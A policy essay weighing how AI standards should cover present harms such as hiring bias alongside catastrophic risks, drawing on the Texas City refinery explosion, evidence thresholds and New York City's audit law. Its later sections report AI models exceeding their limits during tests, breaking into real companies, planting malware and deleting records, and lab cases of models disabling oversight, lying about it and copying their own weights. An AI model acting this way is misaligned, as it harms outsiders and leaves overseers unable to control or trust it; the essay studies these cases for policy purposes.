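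A supporter of separate regimes can answer that governments should add another one. California did so in 2025 with its law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. This approach is reasonable for harms that people have already noticed, but California acted after deaths had made the news, and the next harm of this kind would again have no regulator at first. Frase points out that some risks become known only once a system is in use, and proposes better collection and classification of AI incidents. Separate regimes need this more than a single regime does, because somebody has to collect the cases that neither regulator considers its job.

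### Duplicate audits and unequal protection

A company such as OpenAI trains frontier models, runs a chatbot and supplies models to employers, so it could face three audits. All three might require the same records of training data, past incidents and who can stop a release. Suppose each audit takes ten weeks of staff time, including four on these common records. Three separate audits would take 30 weeks, and doing the common part once would cut that to 22. The saving is worthwhile, but most of the work would remain because it differs between audits. Regulators could also get the saving without merging, by accepting each other's findings. For a small company that makes only a hiring tool, separate regimes may even be cheaper, since it would not have to answer questions about biological weapons.

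The more serious objection is that a government can drop whichever regime it likes less. When the British institute changed its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that a "whole range of harms" could go unaddressed. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with them elsewhere, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The government's reply relied partly on its Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for projects that tackle bias. Such grants may produce useful tools, but they do not replace a public body that tests models.

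However, the British case also counts against relying on a single regime. The institute originally covered "all the risks", but a minister removed bias from its work with an announcement. Colorado's rules had their own statute, so opponents needed a legislative vote to postpone them. A government that wants separate regimes to last should give each its own law and budget, though neither will protect a regime from a legislature that has turned against it.

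## Whether work on one kind of risk hinders or helps work on the other

The four positions depend partly on the factual question of how work on preventing catastrophes affects work on present harms. Many who want standards to put present harms first think that talk of catastrophe takes attention and money away from present harms. Supporters of a single regime expect the two kinds of work to coexist and perhaps to help each other. Another question is whether a company or regulator that gets better at dealing with present harms becomes any better at preventing catastrophes.

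### What warnings of extinction do to public concern

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about such risks makes people worry less about the harms AI causes now. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

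One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short introductory texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second study, and about capability, likelihood and impact in the third.

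| Effect of reading about existential risk on ratings of | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

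The headlines made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the third study, every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and expected the two to have about equally large impacts.

Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after correction. The third study did not replicate the fall, but this does not refute the second study, because the published figures imply that the third measured the effect hardly more precisely, despite its larger sample. The effect on perceived impact is probably small, and its direction is uncertain.

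The experiments also let people express high concern about every risk. A participant could rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose between them. Participants in the first two studies also ranked outcomes, which would force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's published analysis of distraction uses the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following several years of news coverage.

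The main limitation of the experiments is that they measure public concern, not how legislators, standards committees or company staff spend their time. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* is less careful, concluding from the same experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, interprets the experiments better, treating them as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

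Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. If they are right, any significant diversion of attention from one kind of risk to the other probably happens among professionals rather than the public.

### Two research communities that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 44.6% contained only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

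They then built a network of people with more than one paper, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined people from the same community. If members of two communities of about these sizes chose co-authors at random, the figure would be roughly half, so chance doesn't explain the separation.

The separation between safety and ethics researchers may be less complete than 83.1% suggests, however. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed, meaning their work contained keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are within their own community. These figures fit the overall one exactly if the network contains only two categories, so they apparently either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either choice could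 hide a lot of overlap between the two groups.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities, but this is mostly because a few very prolific people connect everybody in the network. When they traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, 58.0% of the chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

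None of this shows that the communities compete. Whether they do depends on whether they need the same resources, which a list of their publications would not reveal. Even people who often write together may compete for the same grant. Roytburg and Miller decline to judge the distraction argument, but they think the split has spread to policy. They cite an international report on AI safety, which they say largely neglects bias, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which does not deal with long-term catastrophes. But the difference in subject could equally reflect a sensible division of labour.

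### Money, committee time and legislation

A direct test of diversion would measure an organisation's work on present harms before and after it started working on catastrophic risks, and compare the change with that at a similar organisation that never did. The minutes of standards committees might provide enough data to test this for committee time. Nobody appears to have published such a study for AI, whether of money, committee time or legislation.

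The evidence is a handful of cases that point in different directions. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction filled the news, and it covered discrimination and privacy along with dangerous capabilities. In 2025 California passed laws on both companion chatbots and catastrophic risks. But the British institute dropped bias from its work when the government narrowed its remit to security. None of these cases shows what would have happened otherwise. Without the warnings, Biden's order might have done more about discrimination, or there might have been no order.

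*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that the claim of distraction depends on several steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws attention away from present harms. Each step could fail. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the talk of existential risk. More investment might also bring more scrutiny of present harms. The paper finds another route more plausible, in which technology executives resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves. That could delay rules on present harms, but it could delay rules on catastrophes just as easily.

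The claim that work on one kind of risk distracts from work on the other is unproven. It is most believable where capacity is fixed, as the argument from limited capacity assumes it is at very small companies. Supporters of a coalition have no better evidence for their hope that each cause will help the other pass legislation.

### What might carry over from present harms to future ones

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that work on today's systems builds the capacity to deal with later ones. Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity each developed their own safety science, but they share some principles. They build in redundancy, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. They also monitor continuously, so that people can notice a problem and recover from it, and pair technical standards with rules that change as evidence comes in.

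Kasirzadeh sees AI safety as the newest member of this family. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce some risk. The review is useful evidence of what safety researchers do, but it can't show that their methods will work on much more capable systems.

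Kasirzadeh answers that objection by pointing to aviation, where early inspections were crude and decades of learning from failures turned them into today's strict airworthiness rules. This will not persuade people who want standards to address severe risks first, since they doubt that society can always learn from AI disasters as it did from plane crashes.

The argument that work on one kind of risk helps work on the other is stronger for institutions than for technical methods. Kasirzadeh proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses. Staff could use it to report a biased medical diagnosis or an AI agent that broke into a computer system unasked, and the same investigators could learn to investigate both. Tests carry over much less well, because bias audits and tests for dangerous abilities need different evidence and expertise.

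Technical work on future risks can also help address present harms. Safety researchers have developed methods for examining a model's internal workings, partly to detect dangerous behaviour, and Roytburg and Miller suggest using them to find out how a model discriminates. They also propose joint benchmarks, which might test both whether a model resists attempts to persuade it to ignore its safeguards and whether it treats groups of people fairly. Such benchmarks would at least show whether a company had improved one at the expense of the other.

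### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Work on present harms would do more than build capacity if those harms helped cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two paths to catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by an AI system far more capable than people. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken society, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

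Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow path with a scenario in which no AI system could have caused the catastrophe alone. For years, AI spreads manipulation and disinformation, makes computer systems less secure, extends surveillance, unsettles markets and erodes people's rights. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already fragile markets crash. People no longer trust their governments or the news, so they riot instead of cooperating, and governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

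An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), made the related argument that harms from existing AI could worsen other existential risks. It called for estimates of how likely each route from present harms to those risks is, but did not provide them.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a health crisis in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but because the world recovered, it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that better monitoring could identify warning signs, but acknowledges that the monitoring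 and the simulations behind it still need to be developed. An auditor could not yet use the theory to pass or fail anyone.

If the accumulative account is correct, reducing present harms partly reduces existential risks, so work on the two does not conflict. But the account would not support work on every present harm equally. Insecure software matters a great deal in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while sexual abuse images do terrible harm to their victims but contribute little to the failure of power grids. Anyone who used the account as the reason to address present harms would have to rank them by how much they weaken society, and many advocates for victims would reject that ranking.

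The theory also offers little protection against a decisive catastrophe. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against such a catastrophe through central control of advanced AI development, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons, and against gradual harm through a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. A government that built only the network could be very good at noticing gradual damage and still be unprepared for a sudden loss of control.

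### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is a well-documented warning against relying on progress with common harms. Workers restarting a 170-foot tower pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died, all contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed close by.

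BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, from process safety, which concerns leaks and equipment failures that lead to fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety and improved it considerably, but it "mistakenly interpreted" its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

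The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the cause of the explosion, which the panel had been instructed not to do. The CSB's 2007 report shows how the misreading worked in practice. In July 2004, managers told a senior executive that the refinery's injury rate was the "best ever". Three workers died there that year, but BP's formula counted a death the same as any other recorded injury. Leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Executives considered stepping in but decided against it because injury rates had improved. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion reported that workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a disaster.

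BP's incentives had the same bias. Until 2003, its bonus formula included how promptly staff completed process-safety tasks. After BP removed that measure, the completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, chose which sites to inspect largely by their injury rates. The CSB also found that this focus, "while important", had reduced attention to rare but catastrophic accidents. Few OSHA inspectors had the training to examine a refinery for them. Critics of AI safety fear the opposite, that work on future risks will draw attention away from present harms. Nobody has yet measured whether work on one kind of AI risk diverts attention from the other.

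Besides the attention to injuries, the CSB blamed years of cost-cutting, including budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and more cuts ordered for 2005, when much of the equipment was already in disrepair. A company that had ignored personal injuries as well might have had the same explosion and more injuries. But the Baker panel found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, which may have weakened process safety. This finding gives the argument from limited capacity some support in a very large company, though the panel did not blame initiatives on personal safety.

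AI companies could easily repeat BP's mistake. Suppose a developer halves complaints about biased answers from its chatbot. Its customers are better off, but its board has learned nothing about whether the model could help someone release a pathogen. If a standard rewards this improvement but doesn't cover the pathogen risk, managers have a reason to neglect that risk, just as staff at Texas City let process-safety tasks slip when bonuses no longer depended on them. A standard that covered only catastrophes would also give managers a reason to neglect bias.

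The comparison is less exact where everyday failures and catastrophes have the same cause. A worker's fall on the stairs reveals nothing about a corroded pipe. But an AI agent's deletion of a customer's files against instructions may well reveal something about how a more capable agent could escape control, because in both cases the system does not do what its developer intended. Such a failure is more like a small leak than a fall, and small leaks did give warning at Texas City. In the years before the disaster, the stack that overflowed had released flammable material in eight other serious incidents, and neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them.

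Safety engineers would call the faulty stack a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this distinction to how organisations develop and deploy AI. An AI company that recorded only harm to its users would miss hazards such as an agent with access to far more systems than its task requires.

BP already had the right kind of figure to watch, its count of leaks. AI developers who accept the lesson of Texas City know not to rely on complaints about bias, but they still have to find out which measurements to use instead.

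## How much evidence a risk needs before a standard should cover it

BP could have learned from its count of leaks, but people who write AI standards often have to decide whether to cover a risk before there is anything comparable to count.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks takes a long time to collect and assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

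Some of the delay in getting evidence is hard to avoid, because testing whether AI helps people make a biological weapon could break national security laws or an international treaty. Researchers often use harmless substitute tasks instead. But developers also disclose only part of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results in internal tests. Governments can require companies to share this information, even though they cannot easily make weapons research safe to carry out.

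People usually discuss the dilemma as a problem about future risks, but the evidence about present harms is incomplete too. Bengio and colleagues found well-documented cases of AI-made scams, blackmail and nonconsensual intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Hardly anyone concludes that standards should ignore them. A harm can therefore deserve a standard before anyone knows how common it is, as long as there is good evidence that it is real.

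### Measuring the danger that AI adds

People often demand evidence of "marginal risk", the danger that an AI model adds beyond what people could do without it. If 100 of every 10,000 attempted frauds succeed with ordinary tools and 130 succeed with a model's help, the marginal risk is 30 additional successful frauds per 10,000 attempts.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea of marginal risk to models whose weights anyone can download, comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Their method, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the existing risk, examines the existing defences, presents evidence of the risk the model adds, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against,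 and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed past studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and fake intimate images, and found that most had not measured the marginal risk clearly.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers one way to do this. It first estimates the damage particular attackers would do to particular targets without significant help from AI, and then the damage if all of them used AI fully.

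Marginal risk is useful, but it can mislead a standards body that compares each model only with the one before. Suppose a standard allows the release of any model that raises the risk of an attack by no more than 5% over the models already available. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5%, all ten would pass, but together they would raise it by 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before ChatGPT, would avoid it.

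The idea of marginal risk is also more useful for some risks than others. A hiring tool that discriminates less than the recruiters it replaced has a negative marginal risk, but an applicant it rejects because of her sex still has a legal complaint. For a loss of human control over AI, no older tool provides a baseline, so nearly all of the risk is marginal and the comparison adds little.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

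In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that if governments adopt "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Laws that legislators pass without clearly understanding a risk may do more harm than good. The researchers also wanted a blueprint matching conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to possible responses. As Transformer pointed out, the blueprint closely resembles the "if-then commitments" behind AI companies' capability thresholds.

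Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a very high bar for evidence would lead governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. Some problems are also easier to measure than others. A record without accidents can be falsely reassuring too, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

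Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. Kayser-Bril used the tobacco comparison against talk of future dangers. Since the comparison can support either side, it is a poor guide to how much evidence a particular risk needs. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't address the argument that badly informed laws can do harm.

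A high bar for evidence can also work against standards for present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said that there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called regulation of it a solution in search of a problem. They add that developers can fairly easily stop a model from insulting a group of people, but subtler biases remain and are harder to detect. Supporters of standards for present harms should therefore be careful about demanding conclusive evidence of future risks.

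In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

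They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined, including the EU, China and the United States, fully required independent risk assessments in February 2025. They answer the objection that the measures would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding ones. This is a good answer for those three companies but not for a small developer, so the measures need a threshold that exempts most firms.

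The two sides have since moved closer. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) says that policy must use scientific evidence and help to generate it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason for governments to seek more evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, along with harm that has already occurred. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much evidence a government should need before it restricts what a developer may do.

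### What waiting costs

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to start writing a standard before a danger exists. Suppose the standard takes L years to write and costs c a year from the day work begins. Once the danger arrives, it has a probability p of causing a loss H each year, and the finished standard would cut that expected loss by a fraction e.

A standards body that waits for the danger to arrive leaves people unprotected for the L years it then spends writing. In each of those years the standard would have prevented an expected loss of e·p·H, so waiting costs e·p·L·H in total. A body that starts t years before the danger arrives avoids that whole loss if t is at least L, but it pays c for t extra years. Starting early therefore pays if

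e·p·L·H > c·t

In an invented example, a danger has a 2% chance each year (p = 0.02) of causing a $10 billion loss (H), and a standard would halve that risk (e = 0.5). The standard takes three years to write (L = 3) and costs $40 million a year (c). Each year without it adds $100 million in expected losses, so waiting until the danger arrives to start writing would cost $300 million, enough to pay for 7.5 years of work. Starting early would therefore save more than it cost if work began less than 7.5 years before the danger arrived. A start less than three years early would give only partial protection, but each year gained would still save more than the $40 million it cost.

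The answer depends heavily on the yearly chance of the loss.

| Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss prevented per year | Longest early start that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 million | 18.75 years |
| 2% | $100 million | 7.5 years |
| 1% | $50 million | 3.75 years |
| 0.5% | $25 million | None |

If the chance is 0.5%, the standard saves less each year than it costs, so it would not be worth having even once the danger existed.

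A standards body can estimate how long a standard will take to write and its cost, which should include what companies spend to comply. It can at least give a range for the size of the loss. The yearly chance of that loss is known to be hard to estimate, because probabilities of AI disasters are so unreliable. But how much the standard would reduce the risk is nearly as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well current ways of managing AI risks work in practice. If the standard in the example cut the danger by a tenth instead of a half, it would save $20 million a year, half of what it costs.

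Nobody knows when, or whether, the danger will arrive. If there is only a 50% chance that it ever arrives, the longest worthwhile early start falls from 7.5 years to 3.75. Below a 40% chance, no early start is worthwhile. Starting very early may also make the standard less effective, because its writers have to guess what the technology will look like.

So we can't use the calculation to decide whether to act early on any real risk. But it suggests that research on whether safeguards work deserves as much attention as estimating the probability of disaster, and testers can already run experiments on safeguards.

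### Cyberattacks since 2024

In 2024 CDT Europe could reasonably call the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control thin. Since then, the evidence has developed quite differently for each of these risks.

The evidence has changed most for cyberattacks. By the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their operations. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. People still made the critical decisions in that attack, and nobody had yet reported a real-world attack that AI carried out entirely on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers other malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

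AI models broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests. Anthropic described three cases on 30 July 2026 and in August found a fourth, from January. It analysed them in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each case the model was asked to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

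Other companies have had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers in that case deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

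These incidents are limited as evidence. Anthropic's testers had asked the models to carry out attacks and had removed their usual safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often an ordinary user would see such behaviour. They also didn't do damage on the scale of a failed power grid. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether AI had made cyberattacks worse overall, since a rise in recorded attacks may be partly due to better detection. But the claim that AI agents can break into real systems with little or no human help is no longer speculative.

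The 2024 surveys may well have been right about the models of their day. But if a standards body had left out cyberattacks because of those surveys, and needed three years to write a new standard, it would still have no standard for them in December 2026.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to complete five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to have access to the internet but not AI, and 77 to have access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants received no training in the tasks, and the models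 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

On the study's main measure, four of the 77 participants with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

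The trial is good evidence that AI models did not turn novices into competent virologists in 2025, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main result is compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The trial also did not examine whether AI helps trained biologists, and experts disagree about whether such biologists or novices are the greater worry.

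The trial is especially valuable as a check on easier tests. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for specific DNA sequences and materials. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI model did better than 94% of experts at solving problems with virology procedures on paper, and someone who had only that figure might have expected the novices with AI to do very well.

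At least one developer has acted on a risk without waiting for proof. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although its tests had found no definitive evidence of this. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, which covers known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

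Requiring stronger safeguards when a developer cannot rule out a danger reverses the usual burden of proof. This is reasonable for a filter on biological questions, which is a relatively minor restriction, though it can frustrate legitimate researchers. Banning the whole model on the same grounds would be much harder to justify, because a developer can almost never prove that something is harmless. Under the policy, the developer also judges its own evidence. The novice trial could help an outside auditor, but it tested models from mid-2025, and someone would have to repeat it with current ones.

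### What counts as a loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Nobody has observed this. At the end of 2025, the group judged that existing systems lacked the abilities it would require, such as carrying out long plans reliably and continuing to run when people try to shut them down.

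However, researchers had seen simpler versions of some of these abilities in laboratories. When experimenters told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers gave a model access to files presented as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server.

The incidents of 2026 added evidence from outside the laboratory. The runs in Anthropic's four cases involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Anthropic at first thought its models had attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were part of a simulation. After closer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real,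 it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that models had coordinated with each other, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the task. These are the behaviours that would matter most for a lasting loss of control. But this is the company's own assessment, and its first account of the incidents was too generous. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months, so the lack of known worse cases is only modest evidence that none have happened.

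The evidence is therefore stronger for some parts of this risk than for others. Models have acted outside the limits people intended and harmed outsiders by doing so. Whether a model could keep operating for months against determined efforts to stop it is still a matter of prediction.

### From watched to audited

A standard can require either monitoring or audits for a risk, depending on the evidence. Under monitoring, a company would write down how the harm could happen, run inexpensive tests and report incidents. Under an audit, outsiders would check specific claims, and a failure would have consequences. Monitoring is process regulation, which Casper and colleagues would introduce while evidence is still weak. An audit that can stop a release is closer to substantive regulation, so it is more reasonable to demand strong evidence before requiring one.

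Moving a risk from watched to audited should not require a disaster. A reasonable test would require a describable path from the model to the harm that includes a step testers can measure, and evidence that a model has taken that step in a real incident or a realistic trial. For misuse, the evidence should also show that the model adds something to what existing tools can do. If the harm would be severe, it should be enough that the developer cannot rule the step out. More burdensome requirements should need stronger evidence, so a ban on a model needs much more support than an order to isolate test systems from the internet.

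By this test, auditors should already be examining AI-run intrusions, just as they examine bias in hiring. They should also check developers' safeguards against biological misuse, because developers cannot rule out that their models would help with it. Loss of control would have to be split into two parts. Auditors could check whether models stay within their permitted limits and whether anyone would notice if they didn't, but a model's ability to survive efforts to shut it down would stay on the watched list until a realistic test showed more of that ability. Risks should also be able to move back to the watched list, for instance if several large trials found that current models gave would-be attackers no meaningful help.

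Naming the triggers in advance, as the 2024 blueprint proposed, would help because companies and regulators will otherwise argue after each incident about what counts as enough evidence. A standards body could also draft an audit while a risk is only being watched. In the earlier example, suppose a draft costs $10 million and cuts the wait for a finished standard from three years to six months. If the danger arrives, the draft saves two and a half years of exposure, worth $250 million. Drafting is worth its cost if the danger has more than a 4% chance of ever arriving, whereas running the full standard early required at least a 40% chance.

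## How well existing audits and tests work

A standard's usefulness depends on the audits and tests that check whether anyone meets it. Outsiders can now examine the record of AI auditing for both present harms and severe future risks. For present harms, New York City is an unusually well-studied case because it has required bias audits of hiring tools since 2023. For severe future risks, the record consists mostly of frontier developers' own safety policies and the tests they run under them. Neither record is good, and the reasons only partly overlap.

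### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

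The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 90 of 200 men, the rates are 0.30 and 0.45, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

The ratio does not show how strong the evidence is. With 6 of 20 women and 9 of 20 men it would still be 0.67, but a gap like that could easily arise by chance. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, partly for this reason. Most of the groups left out under this rule are Indigenous.

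Some tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men do, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 10 of them are women, then 5% of women and 15% of men get an interview, a ratio of 0.33. An audit that follows the rules exactly could miss this disparity.

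The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.33 as long as it publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The idea was that applicants would avoid biased tools and publicity would push employers towards fairer ones.

### Looking for the audits

Publishing audits can work only if applicants can find them. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers as a determined applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. In the autumn of 2023, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

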